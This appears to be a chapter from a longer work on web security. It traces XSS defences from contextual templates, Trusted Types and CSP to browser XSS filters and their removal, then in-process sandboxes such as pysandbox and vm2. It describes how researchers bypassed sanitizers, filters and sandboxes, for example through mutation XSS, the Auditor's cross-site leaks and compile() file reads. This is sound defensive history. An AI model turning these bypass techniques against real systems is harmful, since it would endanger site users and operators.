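Google trained its programmers in these rules and reviewed their code. Kern reports that this reduced XSS but couldn't exclude it from even a moderately complex application. A large application has hundreds or thousands of paths along which text can reach a page, and some run through a database and several programming languages. For each path, a reviewer has to trace the text back to its source and work out which code escaped it. Automated tools had the same difficulty.

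### Templates that know the context

Most sites build pages from templates, which are pages with gaps for the values:

`<a href="{blogUrl}">{name}</a>`

Many template systems apply HTML escaping to every gap, which protects the name here but lets a `javascript:` address through. A contextual template system parses the template, finds that one gap holds a link's address and the other holds text, and applies the right treatment to each, so the programmer doesn't have to choose. Google's strict version also removes the option to switch escaping off.

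This resembles a parameterized query, except that the browser still receives one string and has to parse it, so the template system must parse HTML as browsers do. The template system's task is much easier than MySpace's, because it has to interpret only the programmer's tidy template and can treat every value inserted into it as hostile.

Templates don't cover code that changes a page after it has loaded. For example, assigning a string to JavaScript's `innerHTML` property makes the browser parse it as HTML. Inspecting the string can't establish whether this is safe, because an ordinary string carries no record of how it was assembled. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) makes the same point about SQL queries.

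Google added the record by wrapping strings in special data types. A `SafeHtml` value is guaranteed not to run an attacker's script when a page displays it, and `SafeUrl` gives a similar guarantee for links. Only a few functions, which security experts have reviewed, can create these values, for instance by escaping plain text or filling in a strict template. Google's replacement for `innerHTML` accepts only `SafeHtml`.

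The compiler, which translates and checks code before it runs, enforces the rest. Wang, Bangert and Kern describe in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* how Google listed the browser functions that can turn a string into running code and banned programmers from using them directly. The compiler doesn't trace where a string came from. It rejects direct calls to these functions even if the string is harmless, and a programmer who needs an exception has to ask the security team. This is also a blocklist, but it applies to Google's own code, so Google can list the functions to ban and attackers can't reword the code to get past the check.

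### The browser's own check

A compiler can protect only the code it compiles. Trusted Types moves a similar check into the browser. A site turns it on with an instruction sent with the page. The browser then rejects plain strings at dangerous points such as `innerHTML` and accepts only typed values created by policies, which are functions the site defines. A reviewer can concentrate on those policies instead of checking every place where the code changes the page.

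The security researcher Michał Bentkowski told The Daily Swig that a Trusted Types policy might still contain a mistake or depend on a sanitizer that someone knows how to bypass. Mozilla's engineers worried at first that the system's complexity would make it "difficult to adopt by the long tail of websites", but Mozilla has since added it to Firefox. According to the reference site Website Spec, Chrome and Edge have supported Trusted Types since 2020 and Safari since version 26, and Firefox was the last of the four to add support, in February 2026.

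### What Google counted

Google has published results at several points over more than a decade. They cover different groups of applications and count different things.

| Source | What Google counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kern (2014) | XSS bugs filed against one large application, which moved to strict templates in early 2013 | 31 in 2012 | 4 in the year to mid-2014 |
| Kern (2014) | The same for a second application, only partly moved | 21 | 9 |
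| Wang and colleagues | DOM XSS reports for one product | 10 in the year before | 2 in the year of the change, 1 in the year after |
| The Daily Swig | DOM XSS found in more than 130 services using Trusted Types, in about two years from 2019 | Not given | 0 |
| Kern (2025) | XSS reports for hundreds of applications over several years | Not given | Under one a year in total |

Kern's 2025 report adds that nobody has reported an XSS flaw in Google Photos, which Google built on these frameworks from the start. Hundreds of applications that use a similar type for database queries have gone more than a decade without a reported SQL injection.

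All these figures come from Google employees describing their own work, and none of the studies had a control group. Kern called the 2014 counts anecdotal, since training and changes in the code could also have affected them. The counts also include only the flaws people found, and there may be more. However, Google has paid outside researchers millions of dollars for XSS reports, so many people have had a reason to look for them.

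After Google introduced the compiler checks in early 2018, DOM XSS made up a shrinking share of the serious flaws that outsiders reported, according to company-wide data in Wang and colleagues' study. Over the same period, a growing share of the remaining DOM XSS flaws came from old code that Google had exempted from the checks. Better training or more testing would probably have helped the old code too, so those explanations for the decline are less likely.

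Programmers had little extra work to do. From October 2018 to February 2019, tens of thousands of engineers sent the security team fewer than eight requests for exceptions a week on average. Fewer than 0.1% of changes to JavaScript code needed a security review.

The method may be harder for other companies to use. Wang and colleagues say it helped that Google keeps its code in one shared repository, builds it all with the same tools and requires someone to review every change. The method also relies on programmers meaning well, because JavaScript's type systems have gaps that a determined programmer can use to get around the checks. Kern accepts this in a 2025 report because the method aims to prevent accidents, which cause most of these flaws.

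### When visitors need to send HTML

Escaping doesn't work for a webmail service, which has to display other people's formatting. Kern's 2014 article describes a hypothetical photo-sharing site where members write profiles with fonts and links. The site's editor produces only safe HTML, so a programmer turns off escaping for that field. An attacker then bypasses the editor and sends malicious HTML straight to the server, which doesn't check it. Google's system requires the field to hold a `SafeHtml` value, and the only way to create one from untrusted markup is to run the markup through an HTML sanitizer.

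A good sanitizer parses the markup into a tree instead of searching it for bad words. It keeps only the elements and attributes on an allowlist, then writes the tree out again as text. Samy's trick would fail against a sanitizer that allowed no style information. The remaining weakness is that the browser then parses the new text and may build a different tree from it.

Attackers exploit this in mutation XSS. They write markup that is harmless when the sanitizer parses it but changes when the browser repairs it or parses it again, so that what the sanitizer parsed as plain text becomes a tag. *mXSS attacks* (2013) traces the idea to a quirk that the researcher Hasegawa found in 2007, which looked like a simple bug in one browser. By 2013 Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome were all affected, and the researchers had stored working attacks in Yahoo! Mail and several other webmail programs.

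Sanitizers that run on a server have the most trouble because they use a different parser from the browser's. *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024) tested 11 of them, written in five programming languages, with automatically generated markup that was hard to parse. This markup bypassed all but two. All 11 also removed harmless markup.

DOMPurify, a widely used sanitizer, runs inside the browser. Heiderich, Späth and Schwenk (2017), in *DOMPurify*, argued that sanitizing had to move there because some content reaches the browser encrypted or never passes through the server. DOMPurify can also use the browser's own parser there. But a program typically assigns the clean text DOMPurify returns to `innerHTML`, so the browser parses it a second time. The security company SonarSource lists DOMPurify among the sanitizers that mutation XSS has bypassed, and says such attacks have affected even Google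 Search. Heiderich (2021), who maintains DOMPurify, told a Swiss security conference in *mXSS in 2021* that mutation XSS would continue.

Browsers have recently begun to offer their own sanitizer, the Sanitizer API. In *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, Braun, who is helping to specify the API, contrasts the usual two steps, cleaning a string and then inserting it, with the API's single command, `setHTML()`. The browser parses the markup for the place where it will appear, removes what isn't allowed and inserts the result without turning it back into text. Unlike Dejector, the SQL tool tied to one revision of PostgreSQL's parser, a browser's sanitizer gets each new version of the parser automatically.

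Firefox 148 was the first browser to include the standard version of the Sanitizer API, as Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* announced in February 2026. According to web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API*, Chrome and Edge have supported it since version 146, but Safari doesn't support it. Sites with Safari users therefore still need DOMPurify or a similar sanitizer. The API should remove the main cause of mutation XSS, but it is too new for anyone to know how well it resists attack.

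### Content Security Policy

Jim and colleagues had proposed a different solution in 2007. They argued that a filter can only predict what a browser will treat as a script, whereas the browser itself detects each script before running it, and the site's programmer knows which scripts belong on the page. In their system, the site sent a list of fingerprints of its legitimate scripts, each calculated from the script's full text, and the browser ran only the scripts that matched the list. Supporting this took about 650 lines of new code in each of two browsers. Pages took about 14% longer to display, usually an added delay of a fraction of a second.

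Content Security Policy (CSP), which Mozilla began developing as a standard in 2009, built on this idea. A site sends the browser a policy specifying which scripts may run. Many sites listed approved domains in their policies, so that the browser would load scripts from, for example, the site itself and its analytics provider. These lists were allowlists, so by the argument against enumerating badness they should have worked well.

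*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, a 2016 study by Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo, Lekies and Janc, examined the policies that sites were using and found that attackers could get around most of those meant to restrict scripts. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that CSP is ineffective in many cases. The policies failed because they approved whole domains rather than particular scripts. A large domain may host thousands of files. If just one of them, usually one the site's programmers don't know about, will run code that a visitor supplies, an attacker can load that file with the site's permission.

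The study recommended nonces, which are random numbers that the server generates anew each time it sends a page. The server puts the number both in the policy and in every script tag that the programmer wrote, and the browser runs only the scripts with the matching number. An attacker can't predict the number, so a script tag saved in a comment won't run. The policy now approves individual scripts, as Jim and colleagues' fingerprints did, so a programmer no longer has to know what else is on someone else's server.

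Nonces don't stop DOM XSS that works through code already on the page, because that code has the right nonce. A related attack uses "script gadgets", pieces of a site's legitimate code that turn harmless-looking markup into running script. The survey *Twenty-two years since revealing cross-site scripting attacks* (2022) reports a test in which none of ten defences, including sanitizers, filters and CSP, could handle such attacks. Trusted Types covers part of this gap because it also applies to approved scripts, and a site can use it alongside nonces.

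Small sites have benefited least from CSP. Mozilla concedes that after more than fifteen years of improvements, too few sites had adopted CSP for it to protect "the long tail of the web". A site owner has to write a policy, find out which of the site's own scripts it breaks, and keep it up to date. Mozilla hopes more small sites will use `setHTML()`, which a programmer can substitute for `innerHTML` one line at a time.

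## Browser XSS filters, 2008 to 2019

Strict templates, Trusted Types and Content Security Policy protect only the sites whose programmers adopt them. To protect people on other sites too, Microsoft and Google built filters into their browsers that looked for XSS attacks on any page. Microsoft introduced its XSS Filter in a test version of Internet Explorer 8 in 2008, and Google added the XSS Auditor to Chrome in 2010. Microsoft removed its filter from Edge, its newer browser, in 2018, and Google removed the Auditor in 2019.

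The filters targeted reflected XSS, in which a site's page repeats a script that the attacker put in the request. The browser handles both the request and the page, so a filter could look for a script that appeared in both. The site's owner didn't have to do anything, or even know about the flaw.

Many site owners left publicly known XSS flaws unfixed. In *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters*, Bates, Barth and Jackson (2010) checked 330 random entries from a public list of XSS flaws. Site owners had fixed 87 of them, and another 145 could still be exploited. The rest were dead links or turned out not to be XSS.

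### How Internet Explorer's filter worked

David Ross, the Microsoft engineer who created the XSS Filter, described its design in *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture / Implementation* (2008). The filter examined only visits from another site or from an unknown source, such as a bookmark. It used regular expressions to search the requested address and any submitted form data for text such as a script tag that loads code from elsewhere. A match alone didn't count as an attack, because the site might not include the text in its response.

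For each match, the filter built a signature, a second regular expression to look for in the returned page. Websites often drop or change punctuation before repeating what a visitor typed, so the page might not contain an exact copy. For a script tag, the signature kept the letters, digits and angle brackets, and allowed up to ten arbitrary characters in place of anything else. If the signature matched, the filter changed a letter in the page, turning `<script` into `<sc#ipt`. The browser no longer recognized the tag. It displayed the rest of the page as usual, with a notice that it had modified the page.

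Ross had ruled out both blocking whole pages and asking users questions they couldn't answer. He listed several kinds of reflected attack that the filter would miss, including some on pages that repeated the visitor's text in more than one place.

Hansen (2008), who had worked on the filter, promised in *XSSFilter in Internet Explorer 8.0* that it would protect against "the vast majority of real world XSS attacks". Amit Klein, who had introduced the idea of DOM XSS, called it "a great step forward" but not a conclusive solution in a review that Microsoft (2008) published. Outside researchers were already finding gaps, and Ross (2009), in *XSS Filter Improvements in IE8 RC1*, credited one of them, Gareth Heyes, with finding two HTML features that the filter had overlooked. The Register (2009) speculated in *Microsoft fortifies IE8 against new XSS exploits* that the engineers might never finish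 the job.

### Chrome moves the check

Internet Explorer's filter scanned the page as raw text before the browser parsed it, so it had to predict what the browser would treat as a script using only regular expressions. Bates and colleagues found that the filter altered script tags displayed inside a text box, where they are only text. It also missed scripts that attackers wrote in an unusual character encoding, because the browser decoded them and the filter didn't. The researchers also found a parser mismatch in each of two other filters, noXSS and NoScript.

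The XSS Auditor sat between Chrome's HTML parser and its JavaScript engine, so it examined only what the browser had already identified as script. It searched the request for each script and, if it found a match, didn't pass the script to the engine. It therefore didn't need to imitate the parser or alter the text of the page.

This removed the mismatch with the browser, but the Auditor still had to recognize the attacker's text after the server had processed it, without access to that processing. Because of magic quotes on PHP sites, it had to ignore backslashes, zeros and null characters when it compared the two texts. It also ignored every character outside the basic English set, because servers rewrite accented letters in different ways. If a site changed the text in a way the Auditor's designers hadn't anticipated, the comparison failed and the script ran.

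The design succeeded on speed. The Chromium project's own description, *XSS Auditor*, puts the overhead at "essentially zero" unless a request contains an angle bracket or a quotation mark. A search for O'Brien would trigger further checks, but the browser would still show the results. Bates and colleagues measured no slowdown, while noXSS, which included a whole JavaScript parser, made pages load 14% more slowly.

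Their best-known result is that 96.5% of the 145 working flaws were within the Auditor's scope, meaning they had designed it to stop every attack on those flaws but did not test whether it would. The public list also favoured flaws that automatic scanners find easily, and the sample contained no stored XSS. They said they had "low assurance" that the Auditor caught everything in its scope, but expected to repair the gaps through Chrome's automatic updates.

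### One kind of attack out of four

The fullest account of what went wrong is *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018), published on text/plain by Eric Lawrence, who worked on both Internet Explorer and Edge. Lawrence counts four classes of XSS and says a browser filter can help with only one. In a stored attack, the script is already on the site, so the visitor's request contains nothing for the filter to match against the page. DOM XSS often bypasses this check too, and it became more common while the filters were in use.

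In 2014, *A tale of the weaknesses of current client-side XSS filtering*, by Lekies, Stock and Johns, reported 17 flaws in the Auditor. The academic version of the study, *Precise Client-side Protection against DOM-based Cross-Site Scripting* (Stock, Lekies and colleagues, 2014), tested the filter against 1,602 real DOM XSS vulnerabilities on 958 domains. The researchers bypassed it for 73% of the vulnerabilities, including at least one on 81% of the domains.

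The researchers acknowledge that the Auditor mainly targeted reflected XSS, so 73% isn't its failure rate on the task it was built for. They believed that most of the flaws would also affect reflected XSS, but didn't test this. Four of the 17 flaws came from places the Auditor didn't check, and 13 from the way it compared text. The researchers thought Google could fix some of them, but doubted that any filter of this design could handle a script that an attacker assembles from several pieces.

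Google had also narrowed what the Auditor checked. It stopped checking markup that a page added through `innerHTML` after the checks slowed some sites down. An early version had also broken Facebook's chat, which loaded a script from an address given in the request. Facebook's server checked that the address was its own, but the browser could not confirm this. The designers removed the false positive by no longer covering flaws that let a request choose the address of a script, which none of their 145 examples had involved.

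Browsers open every site for all their users, so even a rare false positive breaks pages for many people, and the sites' owners complain. Lawrence says that this kept the filters conservative and led their makers to declare some attack patterns out of scope. To avoid false positives, Internet Explorer did not check links within a site, so an attacker could fill a page with such a link and wait for a visitor to click it. Chrome checked these links and had more false positives as a result.

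### Time to practise

An attacker could install the same browser as the victim and try variations of an attack in private until one worked. Crispin Cowan of Microsoft gave this as the reason that the filters were "not really defending anyone", and Ross (2016) replied to him in *XSS-Protection notes*. Nobody at Microsoft or Google would learn of the failed attempts, and the finished attack would work on every up-to-date copy of the browser.

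Fixes took much longer. Lawrence says that Chrome released a new version every six weeks and that Internet Explorer took at least a few months. Browser makers had to ship new software to fix a filter, so attackers could keep using a bypass for those weeks or months. A company that runs a prompt filter on its own servers can retrain it without waiting for users to update anything.

Researchers kept finding ways to bypass the filters. MBSD (2016), a Japanese security company, lists a small selection of published bypasses: two for Internet Explorer in 2009, one for Safari in 2010, one for Chrome in 2012 and another in 2013, and one more for Internet Explorer in 2015. Google's policy was to log a bypass of Chrome's Auditor as an ordinary bug, not a security bug. That is defensible, since the real flaw is in the website, but it suggests that Google was prepared to promise little about how well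 the Auditor would stop attacks.

### Attacks that needed the filter

Browser XSS filters missed some attacks, which left users no worse off than before, but they also made new attacks possible, including on sites that had no XSS flaw.

Ross had warned in 2008 that if the filter replaced quotation marks, an attacker could deliberately trigger it to remove one from a page and create an opening. Something close to this happened, and Vulners' *CVE-2009-4074* records that the filter's changes to a page allowed XSS on websites with "no inherent XSS vulnerabilities". Microsoft (2010) fixed the problem in January 2010 and, after a presentation at the Black Hat Europe conference that April, scheduled a further update for June. The presenters, Eduardo Vela Nava and David Lindsay, said that attackers could have used the filter against Bing, Google, Twitter and Wikipedia, according to IT World Canada.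 Yahoo's webmail filter had failed in a similar way in 2006.

Both browsers let a website turn the filter off with the `X-XSS-Protection` header. Google did so for its search engine, YouTube and Blogger because it trusted its own defences more than the edits Microsoft's filter made to pages.

Attackers could also exploit false positives in Chrome's Auditor, even though it didn't edit the page. Neither filter could determine whether a script in the page had come from the request or was already there. An attacker could copy one of the site's own scripts into a link, and the browser would find the script in both the link and the page and block it. Braun, who now helps to specify the Sanitizer API, showed that another site could use this behavior to switch off a page's security code while the rest of the page ran normally. In Internet Explorer, Bates and colleagues had disabled the style sheet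 that kept third-party gadgets inside their boxes on Facebook. A gadget could then draw a fake login form over a genuine Facebook page.

Google responded by blocking the whole page when the Auditor found a match. West, who worked on Chrome, proposed this as the new default in *Intent to Ship* (2016) and called removing scripts "in some ways the worst of all possible worlds". Google already requested full blocking for nearly all its own applications. Internet Explorer's filter had created XSS flaws in a few places where Google's programmers had forgotten to request it. The change reached users in Chrome 57.

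But blocking a page can reveal its contents to another site. Suppose a bank's page includes a short script containing the customer's account number. A hostile site can load that page invisibly in the customer's browser, with a guess at the script in the URL. If the guess is wrong, the page loads. If it is right, the Auditor finds the script in both the URL and the page and blocks the page, which the hostile site may be able to detect. By repeating this with different guesses, the hostile site can work out the account number, even though browsers normally prevent one site from reading another's pages. According to Chromium, the attack worked only on certain pages, and Google closed most of the known ways of detecting a block.

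According to Braun's timeline, it emerged in November 2018 that other sites could detect Chrome's error pages. Google switched back to removing scripts in January 2019, which made the old attack on a site's own code possible again. Most users got that version in April.

| Response to a suspected attack | Who used it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a character in the page | Internet Explorer, by default | Create XSS on a safe page |
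| Leave out the script | Chrome until version 57, and again from 2019 | Switch off the site's security code |
| Block the whole page | Chrome from version 57 until 2019, and sites that asked for it | Learn what the page contained |
| Report it and let the page run | Nobody by default, though Cowan proposed it | Carry out the original attack |

### Removal

Edge had inherited Internet Explorer's filter. In April 2018 Microsoft rebuilt the way Edge loaded pages and accidentally reversed one of the filter's tests, so it checked links within a site and ignored those from other sites. Lawrence writes that while sorting through the many bug reports that followed, the team concluded that the filter "had long been on the wrong side of the cost/benefit equation". Its regular expressions could take several seconds to run on some pages, and engineers had to keep adjusting them. The team removed the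 filter in the October 2018 update instead of repairing it. In the summer of 2016 Ross, who had invented the filter and since moved to Google, had twice suggested that Microsoft disable it, but he received no reply.

Microsoft said that customers "remain protected thanks to modern standards like Content Security Policy", as quoted in The Daily Swig's *XSS protection disappears from Microsoft Edge*. The security researcher Scott Helme doubted this in *Edge to remove XSS Auditor*, objecting first that few sites had adopted the policy. This was a good objection, because a Content Security Policy covers only sites whose owners write one, while the browser filter had required no action from site owners.

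Google's security team had wanted to drop the Auditor for years, but the Chrome team had resisted. Vela Nava, by then a senior security engineer, said in 2018 that Google had found no evidence that the Auditor "stops any XSS". Packt Hub quotes him as saying that his colleagues had spent three months examining every internal XSS bug that triggered it, and had found a way past it each time. The Auditor also made his job harder, because after the browser reported blocking an attack, programmers didn't see why they should fix the bug.

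The Chrome team proposed removing the Auditor on 15 July 2019. Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave five reasons: there were many bypasses, some legitimate sites didn't work, the Auditor leaked information between sites, the leaks were hard to fix, and "once detected, there's nothing good to do". West approved the removal the next morning but wished they could have made the Auditor work. Google disabled it on 5 August and deleted it from Chrome 78. Apple kept its copy for two more years. Fulgham (2021), in *Intent to Remove*, called it "a great idea in its day" whose benefit was now small, "perhaps nonexistent".

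Some websites still send the `X-XSS-Protection` header, often because it is on a compliance checklist. Website Spec advises them to leave it out or set it to 0, which turns off the filter in any browser that still has one.

### What the filters may have prevented

Vela Nava's survey shows that skilled engineers could get past the Auditor, which few people disputed, but not that ordinary attackers did. An attacker who copied a working link from a public list and sent it to a thousand people may never have tested it in Chrome, and the Auditor would have stopped many such links. Security Boulevard's *Goodbye XSS Auditor* (2019) makes roughly this argument, criticizing the Auditor for deterring only less dedicated attackers but accepting that it protected many users. A researcher interviewed in The Daily Swig's *Researcher demonstrates how filter-by-default can introduce further problems for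 user security* went further and called full blocking "a great protector of vulnerable websites" until the leaks came to light.

Neither Microsoft nor Google seems to have counted the attacks its filter stopped. The closest substitute is a week of data that West posted in October 2016, from a version of Chrome for developers. The Auditor removed scripts 2,617 times and blocked 16 pages, or about three or seven page views in every million, depending on which of Chrome's two counting methods is used. The data don't separate attacks from false alarms. West couldn't recall a recent complaint about false alarms, so a fair share of these may have been attacks, or researchers testing for flaws.

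In 2010, the Auditor would have been worthwhile even if it stopped only a few real attacks, because it required nothing of site owners, didn't noticeably slow browsing, and had almost no alternatives. The filters became less worthwhile as DOM XSS grew, researchers found the leaks, and better tools became available. Removing them in 2018 and 2019 was probably right, but that doesn't mean building them was a mistake.

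### Web application firewalls

Similar filters are still used on the server side in web application firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a website and reject those that match their rules. Microsoft's *XSS Filter* page includes a 2013 guide to stopping XSS with the free firewall ModSecurity and the OWASP Core Rule Set, a shared collection of attack patterns.

These firewalls avoid some of the problems that ended the browser filters. An operator can add a rule within hours, without waiting for a browser update, and can switch off a rule that breaks the site. The usual rules also don't compare a request with the contents of the page, so a block reveals nothing about the page. But a firewall that inspects only requests has less information than the Auditor had, because it can't check what the site does with the text or how the browser parses the result. Mutation XSS got past both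 browser filters and such firewalls in 2013. An attacker can also download a free rule set and test attacks against it.

Firewalls work best on narrower tasks, such as blocking attacks on a single known flaw, as hosting companies did for WordPress in July 2026.

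## Sandboxes for untrusted code: pysandbox, vm2 and capability restriction

Databases and web pages became safer when visitors' text stopped running as code. Some programs can't use that remedy because they are meant to run code from strangers. A spreadsheet runs formulas, an online game may run scripts its players write, and an automation service runs the code customers attach to their workflows. The owner of such a program has to let the code run but stop it from reading passwords or deleting files.

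Python and JavaScript both have a function called `eval`, which takes a string and runs it as code. Suppose a shop lets its sellers write their own discount rules, and one of them types `price * 0.9`. The shop's program can pass that string to `eval` and get the discounted price back, so its developers don't have to write their own code to interpret formulas. But `eval` will also run any other code the seller types, with all the permissions of the shop's program.

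Many programmers tried to make this safe by removing some functions before running the seller's rule. They removed those that open files, start other programs or connect to the network, and left the arithmetic. The result is a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. It is also a blocklist of functions rather than text. The seller's code still runs in the same process as the shop's program, so the two share memory and permissions.

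Python once came with a sandbox of this kind, a module called `rexec`. Version 2.2 introduced a new kind of class, which opened new ways out of `rexec`. Python's developers disabled the module in version 2.3, in 2003, because it had known holes that nobody could easily fix, and they left it out of Python 3.

Google's AngularJS, a framework for building web pages, also had a sandbox. AngularJS evaluated small expressions that programmers put between double braces in a page. HTML escaping doesn't change braces, so if a site inserted visitors' text into its templates, a visitor could supply an expression too. The sandbox was supposed to keep expressions away from the browser's more powerful objects, but researchers found ways around it in version after version. The AngularJS team removed it in version 1.6, in 2016. The team said it had never meant the sandbox as a security barrier, and that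 developers who treated it as one were less safe than they thought.

### pysandbox, 2010 to 2013

In 2010 a programmer called Tav wrote a small Python sandbox and challenged Python's core developers to break it, which they quickly did. Victor Stinner still thought the idea was worth pursuing, so he added more protections and released the result as pysandbox that June. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) describes connecting pysandbox to a chat bot on a French Python channel, where anyone could send it code to run. Most of the people who did so were trying to break it.

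Someone found the first hole after three months. Python keeps its built-in functions in a dictionary, a table of names and values, and untrusted code could change that table to tamper with the sandbox's own functions. Stinner wanted to use a protected kind of table, but the interpreter required a real dictionary, so he blocked the common operations for deleting dictionary entries. Someone then found another operation that changed the table, and he blocked that too.

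Seven months later, Stinner dropped the time limit because it couldn't interrupt long calculations in functions written in C. He also blocked access to one attribute of classes to avoid a bug that crashed Python, but then had to unblock it for Python 2.5 because of a different bug.

In the autumn of 2013, a security challenge targeting pysandbox exposed two more vulnerabilities within a day. One involved `compile()`, which turns source text into a form that Python can run. When the source contains a mistake, Python prints the offending line, and an attacker could use these error messages to read any file on the disk, one line at a time. The other involved the record that Python keeps of an error. An attacker could use it to work back through the functions that had been running and reach the trusted part of the program. Stinner blocked both attacks in version 1.5.1.

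The `compile()` hole convinced him that the design itself was wrong. He had blocked the functions that open files, but `compile()`, which has no obvious connection to files, could still open one. To rule out similar holes, someone would have had to audit everything that untrusted code could reach, which in pysandbox was the whole core of Python. Two of the core's directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C, and a single bug could be enough to let code escape the sandbox.

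By then the protections had also made pysandbox nearly useless. Untrusted code couldn't delete an entry from a dictionary, a common operation in Python, and the host program couldn't pass objects to it. Stinner concluded that nobody could use it in practice for anything more complex than `1+(2*3)`. He couldn't offer a looser setting because the sandbox needed all its protections. Unlike a strict allowlist that rejects the name O'Brien but at least keeps attackers out, pysandbox blocked ordinary code and still let attackers through.

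Several companies had nevertheless asked Stinner about using pysandbox on their websites. Other developers had told him from the start that the design was unsafe, and he admits he "had to experience it" before he believed them.

### vm2, 2014 to 2023

vm2 is a sandbox for Node.js, the most widely used system for running JavaScript outside a browser. Patrik Simek started it around 2014 and built it on proxies, which were then a new feature of JavaScript. A proxy is an object that stands in front of another object and intercepts every attempt to read, change or call it. When untrusted code asks for something that belongs to the host program, vm2 supplies a proxy instead of the real thing, and the proxy's code controls what gets through. This is more ambitious than pysandbox, because the two sides can share objects and call each other quickly without leaving the process.

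Researchers kept finding ways past the proxies. Semgrep's *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* (2023) counts eight security advisories in the year before the project closed, almost all for escapes. Singapore's cybersecurity agency issued three alerts about vm2 in under six weeks. The first, *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Library* (2023), covered CVE-2023-29017 on 10 April. The second covered CVE-2023-29199 and CVE-2023-30547 on 20 April, and the third covered CVE-2023-32314 on 19 May. All four flaws had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

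Four days after the last alert, SeungHyun Lee of KAIST Hacking Lab reported another escape, and this time the maintainers found no satisfactory fix. XmiliaH, a pseudonymous programmer who had maintained vm2 for the previous four years, wrote in the project's public discussion, vm2's *Discontinued*, that fixing it would mean "changing the whole sandboxing strategy". According to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning*, Simek announced the end of the project on 11 July 2023, with two critical flaws still open. In his farewell letter, he blamed the growing complexity of Node.js. The library's download page, npm's *vm2*, carried a notice that the library "should not be used for production".

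Some users replied to the announcement by proposing more things to block. One asked whether he could reject code containing certain words, and XmiliaH answered that there were many other ways to call the same functions. Another asked about removing a variable that the published attacks used. A user with simple needs had cut his sandbox down to two kinds of object and found that none of the published attacks still worked. The restriction may well have helped, but he had not tested it against unpublished attacks.

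Another user asked why these flaws had surfaced only after years of work. XmiliaH attributed most of the new ones to places where Node.js intercepts calls that native code should handle, and guessed that nobody on the project had looked there. "I would love to look into all the details of node and v8", XmiliaH added, "but I only have so much time." (V8 is the JavaScript engine inside Node.js.) Stinner had the same difficulty with his 126,000 lines of C. The maintainer of an in-process sandbox has to understand every obscure part of the language, because an attacker may be able to use any one of them to escape.

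### vm2's return

In late October 2025, Simek revived vm2 with version 3.10. *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*, a German news report from heise, found no stated reason for the change of mind. The report covered a new critical escape in January 2026, CVE-2026-22709. vm2 filtered what passed through one function but not what passed through a closely related one.

In May 2026 The Hacker News (2026) listed a dozen more critical flaws in vm2, with severity scores from 9.1 to 10. One, CVE-2026-24120, bypasses the fix for an earlier sandbox escape, CVE-2023-37466. Another, CVE-2026-43999, bypasses an allowlist of the Node.js modules that untrusted code may load. XmiliaH, now credited as a security researcher, reported five of the twelve.

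Later that month, version 3.11.4 fixed four flaws with the maximum score of 10, according to heise's *Node.js*. Part of the trouble was an incomplete blocklist of dangerous modules. In another release, the developers had to add one of the most dangerous modules in Node.js to the blocklist, although they had already blocked others that could do the same kind of damage.

GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package*, a running list of vm2's flaws, had about 45 entries for 2026 by early December. The newest entry affects versions before 3.12.1. A later release, 3.12.2, fixed CVE-2026-100721, a critical flaw in vm2's checks on which outside modules untrusted code may load. OffSeq (2026), a threat-tracking service, lists the flaw as published on 27 September.

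The total makes vm2 look somewhat worse than it is. Some entries describe crashes or leaked information, and many apply only to settings that a careful operator would avoid. The count also rises when more people look for flaws. As of May, heise had seen no warning from the developers that attackers were exploiting the latest flaws. But at least eight of GitLab's entries describe a way around an earlier fix or something it missed, which means the developers failed to fully close holes they already knew about.

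Snyk, a security company that tracks open-source software, counts almost 1.5 million downloads of vm2 a week. Many of those are probably automatic downloads for programs whose owners didn't choose vm2. Snyk also rates the project's maintenance as "healthy", partly because it releases new versions so often, but many of those releases fix sandbox escapes.

Simek's README for vm2 now warns programmers that "new bypasses will likely be discovered in the future" and that they shouldn't rely on vm2 alone. It still describes the library as suitable for plug-ins from vetted authors, or for programs that need fast, close contact between the host program and the sandboxed code. For code from complete strangers, which was the shop's worry, it strongly recommends using something else.

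### Why nobody could finish the list

pysandbox and vm2 failed in much the same way despite having different authors, languages and designs, so the programmers were probably not to blame. In Python and JavaScript, almost everything is an object, including functions, errors and the types of other objects. Both languages also support reflection, which lets a running program examine its own parts. For example, a program can look up a value's type, then look up what that type inherits from. Debuggers and testing tools depend on reflection.

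The objects in a running program form a graph, with an arrow from one object to another if code can get the second directly from the first. Untrusted code starts with the few objects the sandbox gives it. The sandbox is safe only if no chain of arrows leads from those objects to something dangerous, such as the function that starts other programs. Hiding a function by name removes one arrow. To be sure the sandbox is safe, its author has to cut every such chain, but has no complete map of the graph.

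Michiel Borkent's sandboxed interpreter, SCI, had this problem with functions that seemed harmless. SCI allows only listed functions and by default doesn't let code read or write files. Borkent's *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* explains that when SCI runs on JavaScript, a few of the permitted functions can read any property of any value. Starting from an ordinary string, code can follow those properties to a function that runs strings as code, as `eval` does. The allowlist didn't prevent this because the items on it gave code access to objects that weren't listed.

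The graph also grows as languages and runtimes add features. The new classes in Python 2.2 added arrows that the designers of `rexec` had not had to consider. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) records a complete escape from vm2 that works only on version 25 of Node.js, and GitLab lists others specific to version 26. A vm2 user could therefore become vulnerable by updating Node.js, without changing their own code or vm2. The vm2 README warns against allowing all built-in modules because Node.js may add new ones.

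An attacker can sometimes escape without following references between objects to reach a forbidden function. In the `compile()` case, he called a permitted function that opened files for him.

### A boundary outside the language

Stinner came to think that the whole Python process had to run inside an external sandbox. In a reply, Coghlan (2013), another Python developer, wrote that the only sandboxes he "even remotely" trusted were those provided by operating systems. In-process sandboxing was hard even for Lua, a far smaller language than Python. In another message, he wrote that Python developers' standard advice for running untrusted code was to use a separate process restricted by the operating system.

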